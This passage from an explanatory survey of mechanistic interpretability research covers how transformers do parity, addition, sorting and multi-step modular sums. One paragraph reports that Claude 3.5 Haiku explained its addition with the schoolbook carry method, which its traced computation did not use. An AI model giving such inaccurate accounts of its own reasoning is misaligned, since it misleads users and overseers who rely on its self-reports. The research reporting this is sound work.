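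They also found that the models learned parity only when training supplied the correct state at every position. A model trained only on parity, with just the final answer as a target, stayed at about 50 percent accuracy on sequences of 16 to 64 actions. Li and colleagues supplied the state at every position, so the parity-associative mechanism may depend on that format, which ordinary text rarely provides.

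### What a matching signature leaves open

Li and colleagues stress that the signatures are "necessary, but not sufficient", so a model with the associative algorithm's signature may be doing something else. Any method that gathers information over exponentially growing stretches would produce a similar curve, however it combined the pieces. The attention patterns support the associative interpretation but don't prove it. In associative models they form a tree in which later layers read from positions further apart, but the tree has redundant and crossing branches, which Li and colleagues suspect are several overlaid trees.

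Attention patterns show only where a head reads from, so ablating the parity heads would be a stronger test. A parity-associative model should then make errors in parity before it makes errors in the complement. If both kinds of error appeared together, that would suggest that the heads do more than count.

These results also don't show how language models track events in ordinary text. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B descriptions of objects being put into, removed from and moved between seven boxes. They too wrote down the expected probing results first. If the model applied the changes one after another at the last token, probes should be able to read the queried box's earlier contents in earlier layers than its final contents. They found no such order, and concluded that the models gather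 the relevant information in parallel once the question specifies the box.

That probe tests the sequential algorithm well but the associative algorithm poorly, because the associative algorithm never holds earlier states at the last token. After two layers, the last token holds the combined effect of the last four actions. Tang and colleagues also ran a more informative test of the associative algorithm. They looked for updated box contents at the descriptions of the changes, where an associative algorithm should leave some complete states, and could not read them there. They suggest that the models don't need to track each change because the text names every object that moves. They also traced removal to a signal that suppresses the removed object globally, then used this finding to predict new kinds of error and confirmed them.

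Patching can test whether a vector holds a state or a transformation, which the curves alone may not distinguish. *Inside the Loop* (2026) studies transformers that run the same block of layers repeatedly to follow a permutation from one node to the next. It takes replacement activations from two kinds of prompt, one with the same permutation but a different starting node, and one with a different permutation but the same starting node. If the inserted vectors hold only the current node, the model should continue from that node in both cases, following the permutation in its own prompt. If they also hold part of the permutation, only activations from the prompt with a different permutation should disrupt the later steps.

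## Partial algorithms and shortcuts in addition

The permutation models that learned only parity had mastered the part of the task that doesn't depend on order. When adding numbers, the easy part is summing the digits within each column. The hard part is handling a column whose digits sum to exactly 9, because it produces a carry only if it receives one from the right. Several such columns in a row form a cascade, in which a carry from the units column can change the leading digit. A model that writes the leading digit first has to resolve the whole cascade before it writes anything.

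### A one-layer model that checks two columns

In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to add five-digit numbers. Training used fewer than 2 million of the 10 billion possible problems, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

To work out a digit in the middle of the answer, the model combines information from three columns. One head supplies the sum of the current column's digits, modulo 10. Another supplies the state of the next column to the right, which may carry, sum to exactly 9 or do neither. The remaining head indicates whether the column after that carries. The MLP then has 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations to turn into an answer digit. If s_i is the sum of the two digits in column i, the rule is

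digit_i = (s_i + [s_(i−1) ≥ 10] + [s_(i−1) = 9 and s_(i−2) ≥ 10]) mod 10

where a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise.

For 45 + 55, the tens digits sum to 9 and the units carry, so the rule correctly puts a 1 in the hundreds place. For 445 + 555, the thousands digit depends on a carry that starts in the units and passes through two columns that sum to 9. The rule doesn't use the units to compute the thousands digit, so it gives 0000 instead of 1000. The trained model had low loss on simple cases like the first and high loss on cascades like the second.

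The model computes the column sums and carries of the schoolbook method, but it follows a chain of carries through only two columns and has no other method for longer chains. With random digits, this rule gets the thousands digit wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.45 percent of problems, which is easy to overlook in a test score. Quirke and Barez had added extra cascades to the training data, so a lack of examples doesn't fully explain the errors. They suspect that the model is too small to handle both ordinary carries and cascades accurately.

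The evidence is strongest for the head that adds the current column. Replacing its output with an average raised the loss on problems without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while doing the same to either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. Quirke and Barez say they have not tested whether the MLP contains a 60-entry table. They also did not work out how the model computes the first two answer digits, which it learned faster and more accurately than the middle ones.

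### One digit of lookahead

Much larger models have trouble with shorter carry chains. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, studied Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit per token. They propose that when such a model writes a digit, it predicts the carry from only the next column to the right. For 147 + 261, that column is enough to get the hundreds digit right, because the tens digits sum to 10 and produce a carry whatever the units digits are. For 147 + 255, the tens digits sum to 9, so the carry depends on the units digits, which the proposed method doesn't use.

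Let t be the digit sum of the next column and k the number of numbers in the problem. The carry into that column is at least 0 and at most c_max, which is 9k/10 rounded down. In the formal version of the hypothesis, the model chooses at random between

t/10 and (t + c_max)/10, both rounded down

With two numbers, c_max is 1, so the carry from the units is either 0 or 1. If the tens digits sum to 10, the carry into the hundreds is 1 in both cases, so the model's choice between them doesn't matter. If the tens digits sum to 9, the carry into the hundreds is 0 in one case and 1 in the other, and the model has to guess.

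Baeumel and colleagues tested this on 100 problems of each of five kinds. The last two columns give the percentage of correct hundreds digits.

| Kind of problem | Example | Predicted | Mistral | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Units carry into the tens only | 236 + 125 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Tens carry by themselves | 252 + 163 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
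| Tens sum to 9, units carry | 246 + 155 | 50 | 77 | 81 |
| Tens sum to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 50 | 71 | 86 |

The errors occur where the hypothesis predicts, but less often than it predicts. A model that ignored the units could not tell the last two kinds apart, so it could not average much better than 50 percent on them. Mistral averaged 74 percent and Gemma 83.5 percent. Some information about the units must therefore reach the hundreds digit, and one digit is better understood as the distance at which lookahead becomes unreliable.

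The overall accuracies obscure this. Two digits have 19 possible sums, of which only 9 is ambiguous, so Baeumel and colleagues predict an accuracy of (18 + 0.5)/19 = 97.4 percent. That treats the 19 sums as equally likely. With random digits, a sum of 9 comes up one time in ten, so the hypothesis really predicts 95 percent. For up to ten numbers, the ambiguous share is (k − 1)/10, and the predicted accuracy is 1 − (k − 1)/20. This table compares both predictions with the accuracy on the hundreds digit when the prompt included one solved example:

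| Numbers added | Original prediction (%) | Prediction for random digits (%) | Gemma (%) | Mistral (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 97.4 | 95 | 98.0 | 97.5 |
| 3 | 92.8 | 90 | 96.5 | 93.8 |
| 4 | 87.8 | 85 | 90.7 | 81.4 |
| 5 | 82.6 | 80 | 83.9 | 70.8 |

Baeumel and colleagues describe their heuristic as an upper bound on the performance of such models, but Gemma exceeds it in every row. Mistral falls well below it when adding four or more numbers, so something else must also cause errors there. The hypothesis does explain why sums of several numbers are harder. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits sum to 28, so the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3, depending on the carry from the units.

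The probing evidence is weaker. While the models were generating the hundreds digit, linear probes recovered the answer's units digit less than 24 percent of the time at every layer. A probe for the units carry would have been a better test, since a linear probe may recover the carry but not the digit.

Llama-3-8B's tokens hold up to three digits, and the model got at least 99 percent of the hundreds digits right on all five kinds of problem. Baeumel and colleagues therefore tested it on six-digit numbers, whose sums take two tokens. Its accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply on problems such as 111,382 + 111,634, where a carry from the tens has to pass through a hundreds column that sums to 9. So Llama could resolve a cascade of carries within one token but often failed when the cascade crossed between tokens. Baeumel and colleagues leave open whether larger models look further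 ahead.

### Errors near the carry threshold

Wen and colleagues explain similar errors in a newer model, Qwen3-4B, in a different way. Their carry potential, Φ, measures how much the lower columns add up to. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255 it is 9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02. They propose that the model estimates Φ with some random noise and rounds the estimate down to get the carry. If δ is the fractional part of Φ and σ the size of the noise, then

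P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. They fitted this curve to the model's off-by-one errors on sums of three ten-digit numbers. The fit gave σ ≈ 0.05 and explained 80 percent of the variation in the error rate.

The two accounts agree on many problems, but they can be separated. This table applies both formulas to three-digit sums, borrowing the value of σ from Qwen3-4B for illustration:

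| Problem | Tens digits sum to | Φ | Wrong carry, one-digit lookahead (%) | Wrong carry, noisy estimate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 147 + 293 | 13 | 1.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 147 + 255 | 9 | 1.02 | 50 | 34 |
| 149 + 259 | 9 | 1.08 | 50 | 5 |
| 150 + 250 | 10 | 1.00 | 0 | 50 |

Problems like the last two would be a cheap test, since they require no access to the model's activations.

Wen and colleagues also measured which step fails. They computed each answer digit from two probes, one for the column sum and one for the carry, and then replaced one probe's reading with the true value. With both probes, 86.7 percent of digits were right. Using the true column sum instead raised this to 90.5 percent, and using the true carry raised it to 96.0 percent. So Qwen3-4B represents the column sums well, but the carry less well. It uses an estimate of how large the lower columns are in place of an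 exact carry.

They also tried to show that the model uses this estimate. At the last layer, they pushed activations from the average for "digit 4, carry 1" towards the average for "digit 5, carry 2". The output changed from 4 to 5, and activations already near the boundary needed a smaller push. This is weak evidence for a carry direction, because the two averages also differ in the digit the model is about to write, and any large enough push towards 5 at the last layer will produce a 5. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not located the circuit that does the arithmetic.

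### A bag of heuristics

The errors show where the schoolbook method breaks down, but a model could get the other sums right without using that method. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) investigates the mechanism behind correct answers in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. It uses numbers that each model reads and writes as a single token, so the model has to produce all the digits of the answer at once.

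Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching to find a circuit for each arithmetic operation. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the middle and later layers produce the answer. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with averages, the circuit scored 0.96, where 1 means it matches the full model. The score compares the right answer's logit with the highest logit, so a circuit can score well even if a wrong answer ranks first. In Llama 3 8B, they then narrowed each of the later MLPs down to about 200 neurons, or 1.5 percent, with little loss.

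They plotted the activity of each of these neurons for every pair of numbers, and many of the plots had simple patterns. In 226 − 68, for example, one neuron in layer 24 is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits or two equal numbers. Nikankin and colleagues distinguish two types:

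- **Direct heuristics** depend on both numbers and promote particular answers.
- **Indirect heuristics** depend on one number and mostly supply information to later layers.

Several neurons can together identify an answer that none of them identifies alone. If one promotes results from 150 to 180 and another promotes results that end in 8, then 158, 168 and 178 get support from both. If a third promotes results from 130 to 160, only 158 has support from all three. Because each neuron promotes whole answers, this method doesn't need the column sums or carries of the schoolbook method.

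An automatic procedure matched 91 percent of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern. Nikankin and colleagues then switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 points on problems that fit the pattern, and by less on other problems. In a second test, they switched off neurons chosen separately for each problem, based only on which patterns the problem fits. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose patterns didn't fit.

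The model's mistakes were harder to explain. On average, the problems it got wrong fit more heuristics than the ones it got right, not fewer as Nikankin and colleagues had expected. The neurons gave the right answer slightly less support on the problems it got wrong. Unlike the lookahead hypothesis, this explanation can't predict a mistake from the digits alone.

A search of Pythia-6.9B's training checkpoints found no earlier algorithm that the heuristics might have replaced. The search ran from step 23,000, when the model first did arithmetic well, to the end of training at step 143,000. On average, neurons that kept their role until the end accounted for 79 percent of the heuristics' contribution at each checkpoint.

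### Adding numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B do have a definite algorithm, and that they add numbers as angles, like the small networks trained on modular addition, but with periods that suit decimal numbers. Nine values represent each number: the number itself, plus a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this representation a generalised helix, because a straight line combined with a circle makes a helix.

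For 36 + 59, the two most useful periods give:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | The answer ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The answer is 95, or 95 plus a multiple of 100 |

With a period of 100, neighbouring numbers are 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. With a period of 10, they are 36 degrees apart, which makes the last digit much more reliable. The straight-line part of the helix separates 95 from 195. The method does not add column by column, and it needs no separate carry because the period-100 angle covers the whole number.

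Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the representation by running GPT-J on a problem with the wrong first number and patching in a vector for the right one. The real vector raised the right answer's logit by 8.34. A vector rebuilt from the nine helix values raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical summary of the same size and 3.09 for a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the flexibility of the fit alone does not explain the result.

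In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix of the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. About 1 percent of the neurons were enough to solve 80 percent of the problems. Replacing the inputs to those neurons with fitted waves in a, b and a + b kept about three quarters of that performance.

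Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLPs perform the central step, turning two helices into the helix of the sum, so they infer the use of angle-addition formulas from the MLPs' inputs and outputs. Their most detailed results come from GPT-J, which got only 80.5 percent of the sums right. In Llama 3.1 8B, which got 98 percent right, the helix of the sum accounted for less of the effect than in GPT-J. They suspect that Llama's gated MLPs are the reason, and they allow that the angle method may be one of several that a model combines.

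### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They worked with features, recurring patterns in the activations that a separately trained network extracts, and followed which features activate which others. The calculation splits into two paths:

1. **Rough size:** features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
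2. **Last digit:** features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5.

The two results together give 95. The rough path only has to produce an estimate between 90 and 100, because the nearest other numbers ending in 5 are 85 and 105. Claude has memorised the table of one-digit sums, as schoolchildren do, but it roughly estimates the total instead of carrying and adding the tens column.

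The last-digit features are also active outside arithmetic prompts. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature for adding 6 and 9 helps predict the year of publication. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does the addition, since 9 + 9 = 18 and the new year also ends in 8.

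When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The trace contained no such steps. Their explanation is that the model learned to explain sums from the explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums by a separate process. A model's description of its own arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of how it computes the answer.

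### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

A model's accuracy can depend on how a problem is written. Llama-3-8B correctly answered 75 percent of a set of multiplication problems when they were written in symbols, 97 percent when they were in Python code and 65 percent when they were in words. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked whether such gaps arise because the model has a different mechanism for each format.

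For each format, they used attribution patching to pick 2,000 candidate neurons per layer, reranked these with exact patching and kept the top 200. They then looked for neurons in all three lists. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and fell as they included more, so the most important neurons are also the most widely shared. Averaging out the shared neurons quickly destroyed the model's preference for the right answer, while averaging out the same number of random ones did little. For addition and subtraction, the shared neurons were also nearly sufficient without the other MLP neurons in the later layers, provided that attention and the earlier layers stayed intact.

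The model solved some problems in one format but not in another. For these problems, copying the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 percent in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The experiment is better evidence against separate circuits than for the claim that the shared circuit's state causes the failures. The copied activations come from late-layer neurons that promote answers directly, in a run that had already found the right answer by that point, so copying these activations could fix a mistake made much earlier. If the model had taken the wrong number from a word problem, the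 same patch would probably still correct the answer.

The neurons' roles were less consistent across formats than their locations. For addition, 54 percent of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same heuristic categories in all three formats, and for most of the others the categories overlapped considerably. For the other operations, 20 to 25 percent of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same categories.

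*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* by Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) reports a similar result for whole circuits in five models, including three sizes of Qwen3. Using EAP-IG, they found similar circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three", but a different circuit when the task was only to spell out the same expression in words. So the circuit depends more on the calculation than on the symbols, which is evidence against the idea that models simply memorise strings such as "36+59=95".

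### Heuristics or an algorithm

Neither form-invariance nor the ablations can settle whether these neurons are a collection of tricks or parts of one method. Nikankin and colleagues regard wave-like features as a small part of a larger collection, while Kantamneni and Tegmark regard the neurons as parts of a single procedure. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and some of their disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. For example, a neuron whose input is a wave in a + b with a period of 10 is most active for sums with one particular last digit. Nikankin and colleagues would call it a remainder heuristic, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would call it a reader of the helix. Both groups would expect removing the neuron to reduce accuracy most on sums with that last digit.

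A list of heuristics can also leave part of the addition unexplained. To respond to sums between 150 and 180, a neuron needs some information about the sum. In Llama-3-8B, Naganna and colleagues assigned about 2,300 category labels to the shared addition neurons, and 79 percent of those labels refer to the result rather than to the numbers being added. The labels also depend on which answers a neuron promotes, so the figure doesn't prove that the neurons detect the result. But if many of them do, earlier neurons must already have done part of the addition.

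A better test would compare the two accounts on details that a single formula can't capture. Nikankin and colleagues found heuristics with gaps, such as neurons that respond to most problems of a certain kind but miss some. It would favour a bag of heuristics if those gaps are irregular and explain the model's mistakes, and an algorithm if the fitted waves predict the mistakes. The waves recovered about three quarters of the performance in GPT-J, so a common formula covers much of the behaviour, but special cases could account for the remaining quarter.

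Dalton argues that the carry is essential to addition, so circuits without one may be incidental to how the model adds. The schoolbook algorithm does need a carry, but the angle method and the two paths in Claude both add correctly without a separate one. Probes that find a carry, such as those in *Addition in Four Movements*, don't settle whether circuits without one are incidental.

The accounts describe similar methods. Claude combines a rough size with an exact last digit. The helix has a period of 100 for the approximate value and a period of 10 for the last digit, and the bag of heuristics contains both range and remainder neurons. Qwen3-4B, which writes one digit at a time, combines a column sum with an estimate of how much the lower columns add up to. This evidence best supports the view that language models answering in one step do structured arithmetic, using an estimate of size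 instead of the schoolbook carry. How finely they divide the calculation depends partly on tokenisation, and Nikankin and colleagues warn that studying a model with single-digit tokens might lead to different conclusions from theirs.

Satariyan and colleagues see no conflict between the heuristics in large models and the explicit carry in their small multiplication model, because ordinary training text never requires a model to carry systematically. Models that write out their working are a separate case, since each written step gives them another chance to handle a carry. Dalton knows of no earlier work showing that such a model uses a conventional addition algorithm.

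## Models with perfect scores and different mechanisms

In the addition models, mistakes helped reveal the shortcuts. A model that gets every test problem right has no test mistakes to examine, and two models with the same perfect score can still work differently. Researchers can tell the two apart by removing or redirecting parts of the network. Knowing how the models differ helps researchers construct inputs that only one of them gets right.

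### Two ways to sort sixteen numbers

*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) studies small transformers that sort lists of 16 different whole numbers, usually between 1 and 256 and in random order. The model writes the numbers from smallest to largest, so at each step it has to find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it just wrote. If the list contains 12, 40, 43 and 97, the number after 40 should be 43. The gap is the difference between these two numbers, here 3.

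The models had two layers with one attention head each, although one attention layer is enough for this task in principle. They had no position encodings, which would have tied them to the list length used in training. The models reached 100 percent accuracy, and they couldn't have done so by memorising lists because every training batch contained new ones.

Gatmiry and colleagues then removed only the second attention layer from each trained model. Some models still sorted every list, while the others sorted almost none, with none in between. The training data was the same in every run, so the difference came from the random starting weights. Removing the first attention layer broke every model.

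Models that don't need the second attention layer are called single-stage, and the others are called two-stage. In single-stage models, attention spreads over several candidates for the next number, with about 3.6 numbers receiving a weight above 0.04. These models are right even when a wrong candidate receives the most attention, so the MLPs probably determine the answer. In two-stage models, each attention layer gives a weight above 0.04 to only about 1.5 numbers.

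### How two-stage models divide the work

Two-stage models fail on whole lists without their second attention layer, but most still write the right next number when the gap is 1. At larger gaps they need the second layer. The attention weights are consistent with this, since the first layer attends more, as the gap grows, to the separator at the end of the list and to numbers the model has already written, none of which can be the answer.

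To test this causally, Gatmiry and colleagues redirected attention in 23 two-stage models, using lists of 32 numbers between 1 and 512. They forced one layer to attend to a wrong number they chose and counted how often the model then wrote that number. The first attention layer can influence the output through the second or by bypassing it. They changed only the bypassing route, so the second layer received its normal input.

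At a gap of 1, redirecting the first layer and redirecting the second layer both worked, but how well they worked varied widely between models. On about 20 percent of inputs, either intervention alone was enough to change the output. By a gap of 10, redirecting the first layer worked much less often, and by 20 it almost never worked. Redirecting the second layer worked nearly every time at these larger gaps.

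At middling gaps the two layers seem to work together. The first layer attends most to the right number about 86 percent of the time, and the second about 99.5 percent. The first layer probably supplies a rough upper limit, which leaves the second fewer candidates to compare. With 250 as the current number, Gatmiry and colleagues forced the first layer to attend to a larger number, and the second layer usually attended most to a number between the two. As they raised the forced number, the number the second layer attended to most also rose, until it levelled off at about 300. This pattern does not hold at very small gaps, where the first layer can often provide the answer by itself.

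### Crowded lists and longer lists

When 16 numbers are drawn at random from 1 to 256, the average gap between neighbors in sorted order is 257/17, or about 15. A list still contains about one pair of consecutive numbers on average. Single-stage models score 100 percent on such lists, so they must be able to handle an isolated close pair. But they fail on lists of only consecutive numbers, such as 101 to 116 in random order, which two-stage models sort correctly. Such a list comes up about twice in 10²³ random draws, so an ordinary test set will never include one.

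Longer lists from the same range are more crowded. With 128 numbers, half of the gaps are 1, and with 256 they all are. This fits the results for models trained only on lists of 16. Two-stage models sorted lists of every length up to 256 almost perfectly, while single-stage models got worse as the lists grew. On lists of 128, the first attention layer gave noticeable weight to 8.7 numbers in single-stage models and 3.1 in two-stage ones.

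Changing the training length supports the same explanation. After training on lists of 32, single-stage models got 89 percent of the numbers right in a fully consecutive list, but if the errors were independent, only about 3 percent of such lists would be entirely correct. After training on lists of 64, where close numbers are common, single-stage models made no errors on consecutive lists.

However, long training lists contain few large gaps, and models trained on them fail at gaps that other models handle. Two-stage models usually handle larger gaps than single-stage models do, but they also fail abruptly beyond some gap size, so the two-stage solution isn't a fully general sorting algorithm either.

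Small changes to the starting weights determine which solution a model learns. The two-stage solution appeared in 26 of 100 models when both layers started at a scale of 0.01. Raising the second layer's scale to 0.013 increased this to all 100, and raising the first layer's to 0.012 instead reduced it to zero. A larger range of numbers also makes the two-stage solution more likely, and a wider model makes the single-stage one more likely, perhaps because training uses the second layer when the task is hard for one layer.

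Whether the removal test predicts failure on longer lists depends on the architecture. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, every model was single-stage, yet all of them sorted longer lists well. Even one-layer models with two heads did so. Among four-layer models with one head per layer, those that needed only the first attention layer failed on longer lists and those that needed two or more succeeded, but the neat division by gap size was gone. A researcher therefore can't predict failure just from finding that a layer is removable, and still has to test the crowded lists.

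### Finding the smallest number

Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same two-layer architecture to output only the smallest of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, with repeats allowed. Removing the second attention layer again separated the models, but this time the single-stage models did better on longer lists.

The two types have different weak inputs. Two-stage models get worse when many numbers lie close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists grow. Single-stage models cope better with those lists but worse with repeated numbers. Repeats may be hard because of how softmax divides attention. Suppose the minimum has an attention score of a_1 and each of n copies of the next number has a score of a_2. The minimum gets more total attention than the copies only if

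e^(a_1) > n · e^(a_2), or a_1 − a_2 > log n

With 15 copies, the scores must differ by at least 2.7. An extra layer may help to make this difference large enough.

Repeats also become more common in longer lists, so this explanation works only if crowding near the minimum does more damage than repeats do. Gatmiry and colleagues leave a closer study to future work. On a third task, giving change by always taking the largest coin that fits, models that relied more on the second layer tended to handle longer inputs better, but the models didn't fall into two clear groups. So needing more layers isn't a good or bad sign in general.

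### Sums that a model solves step by step

The order in which problems present their information can also determine what a model learns. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch on chains of additions and subtractions modulo 23. In "a=4+6, d=a+5, c=1+d", for example, a is 10, d is 15 and c is 16. The model has to give the last value without writing down the others.

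When the steps always appeared in the order of calculation, the model learned problems of up to five steps perfectly. It also solved 99 percent of six-step problems and nearly 90 percent of seven-step ones, which were longer than any in its training data.

To find out whether it computes the intermediate values, Lin and colleagues used activation patching with two kinds of replacement prompt:

| Prompt | a | d | c |
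| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original: a=4+6, d=a+5, c=1+d | 10 | 15 | 16 |
| d unchanged: a=4+1, d=a+10, c=1+d | 5 | 15 | 16 |
| d changed: a=4+1, d=a+4, c=1+d | 5 | 9 | 10 |

If the model passes only the value of d to the third step, patching in activations from the "d unchanged" prompt should not affect the answer from that step onward. If it keeps the separate numbers until the end, they could still change the answer. The effect of patching faded between the second and third steps when d was unchanged but stayed strong when d changed, which is good evidence that the model computes d and reuses it.

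The usual metric, logit difference, doesn't work here because the first two prompts have the same answer. Lin and colleagues instead measured how much each patch lowered the correct answer's logit, as a share of its original value. Each patch covered a block of two layers and two tokens because smaller patches had little effect, so the locations are approximate.

Another experiment limited how far back each token could attend. With a window of six tokens, the length of one step, the model lost its ability completely, but accuracy recovered quickly once the window reached into the previous step. This recovery suggests that each step needs only the one before it. The failure is less informative, because almost any method would fail without access to earlier steps.

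### Sums that a model solves with a shortcut

Lin and colleagues then trained the same kind of model on problems with the steps in varying order. This model did much worse, and its errors tended to occur when a step subtracted a variable from a number, as in b=3−a.

Many of these problems have a shortcut. For a=6+2, b=a−3, c=4+b, a model can add up the numbers with the signs in front of them: 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. But if the second step is b=3−a, subtracting a flips the signs of 6 and 2, so the answer is 4 + 3 − 6 − 2 = −1, which is 22 modulo 23. The shortcut instead gives 6 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 15. A number's sign flips once for every later step that subtracts the running result, so a model that skips the intermediate values would have to keep count of those steps.

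This table gives the accuracy, in percent, on problems grouped by how many of their steps subtract a variable. The last column is for the original test set, which mixes all of these groups. Guessing would score about 4 percent.

| Problem and order of steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Original test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 steps, forward | 100 | 83 | 35 | – | – | 87 |
| 3 steps, reverse | 100 | 73 | 15 | – | – | 81 |
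| 4 steps, forward | 100 | 33 | 8 | 12 | – | 57 |
| 4 steps, reverse | 100 | 15 | 8 | 10 | – | 51 |
| 5 steps, forward | 92 | 20 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 43 |
| 5 steps, reverse | 90 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 38 |

Changing the wording of a single step can turn a problem this model solves into one it usually gets wrong. A quarter of the later steps in the test data subtract a variable, so about 32 percent of five-step problems contain no such step. Weighting the forward results by how often each case occurs gives an expected accuracy of 57 percent for four steps and 39 percent for five, close to the measured 57 and 43 percent. So accuracy falls with length mostly because longer problems contain more of these subtractions.

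The model trained on a fixed order showed only slight variation on the same kind of problem, even with seven steps. But its task was easier in another respect, because the variable in each step always came from the step before, so the model never had to look up a name. Lin and colleagues regard this as a fixed pattern that the model exploits, and shuffling the steps would be the natural way to test for it.

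A larger model with 24 layers, also trained from scratch on varying orders, did no better than the 12-layer one. Models that started from pretrained weights did. These are some of the results on five-step problems in forward order:

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 12 layers, no earlier training | 92 | 20 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-2 Medium, pretrained | 100 | 98 | 99 | 97 | 5 |
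| The same, with far more training problems | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, pretrained | 100 | 98 | 79 | 62 | 40 |

Lin and colleagues take the remaining failures as a sign that these models use the shortcut too. The shortcut can't fully explain them, because adding up the signed numbers would also fail on problems with one, two or three such subtractions. Its result also shouldn't depend on the order of the steps, yet with three subtractions the pretrained GPT-2 Medium fell from 97 percent in forward order to 6 percent in reverse.

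Patching this model on three-step problems gave some support for a weaker version of the claim. Only the activations at the number tokens and the output position mattered, unless a step subtracted a variable, in which case the variable's token mattered too. The model may add the numbers directly where that works and compute intermediate values in at least some other cases.

### Large language models without written reasoning

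Lin and colleagues found the same pattern of errors in the large models of 2024. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to about 30 percent when two steps subtracted a variable. It did better than that on nine-step problems without such steps. A model that computed one step at a time should make more errors on nine steps than on three, so this is fairly strong evidence of a shortcut, even though nobody could inspect GPT-4o's activations.

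Newer models can carry out more steps without writing them down. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used a task designed to exclude shortcuts. The prompt describes several chains of equal length that start from one point, and names the end of one chain. The model has to name the first link of that chain, which it can't infer from the links near the start. With further training, GPT-4o learned to solve problems with up to five hidden steps. GPT-5.4 managed seven with only a few examples in the prompt. Xu et al. counted accuracy detectably above chance as success, so these results don't show that the models were reliable.

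Models have made similar progress on questions that chain facts together. According to the January 2026 post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 percent of questions that combine two facts and 34 percent of those that combine three. In September 2026, Subramani compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, with at least 20 attempts at each. For one prompt, the model had to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time and Sol 30 percent of the time. When the prompt described Belgrade only as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube, Astra scored 70 percent and Sol 0. Subramani estimates that Astra can chain four or five steps and Sol two or three.

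Of these tests, Subramani's are informal, and none includes sums that subtract a variable. They show that current models can combine more hidden steps than GPT-4o could, but they don't show whether the shortcut for sums has disappeared.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Two networks can also differ internally while both are right on every possible input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Some learned the Clock, which is the angle method described earlier. Others learned the Pizza, which also places the numbers on a circle but uses the midpoint between the two being added.

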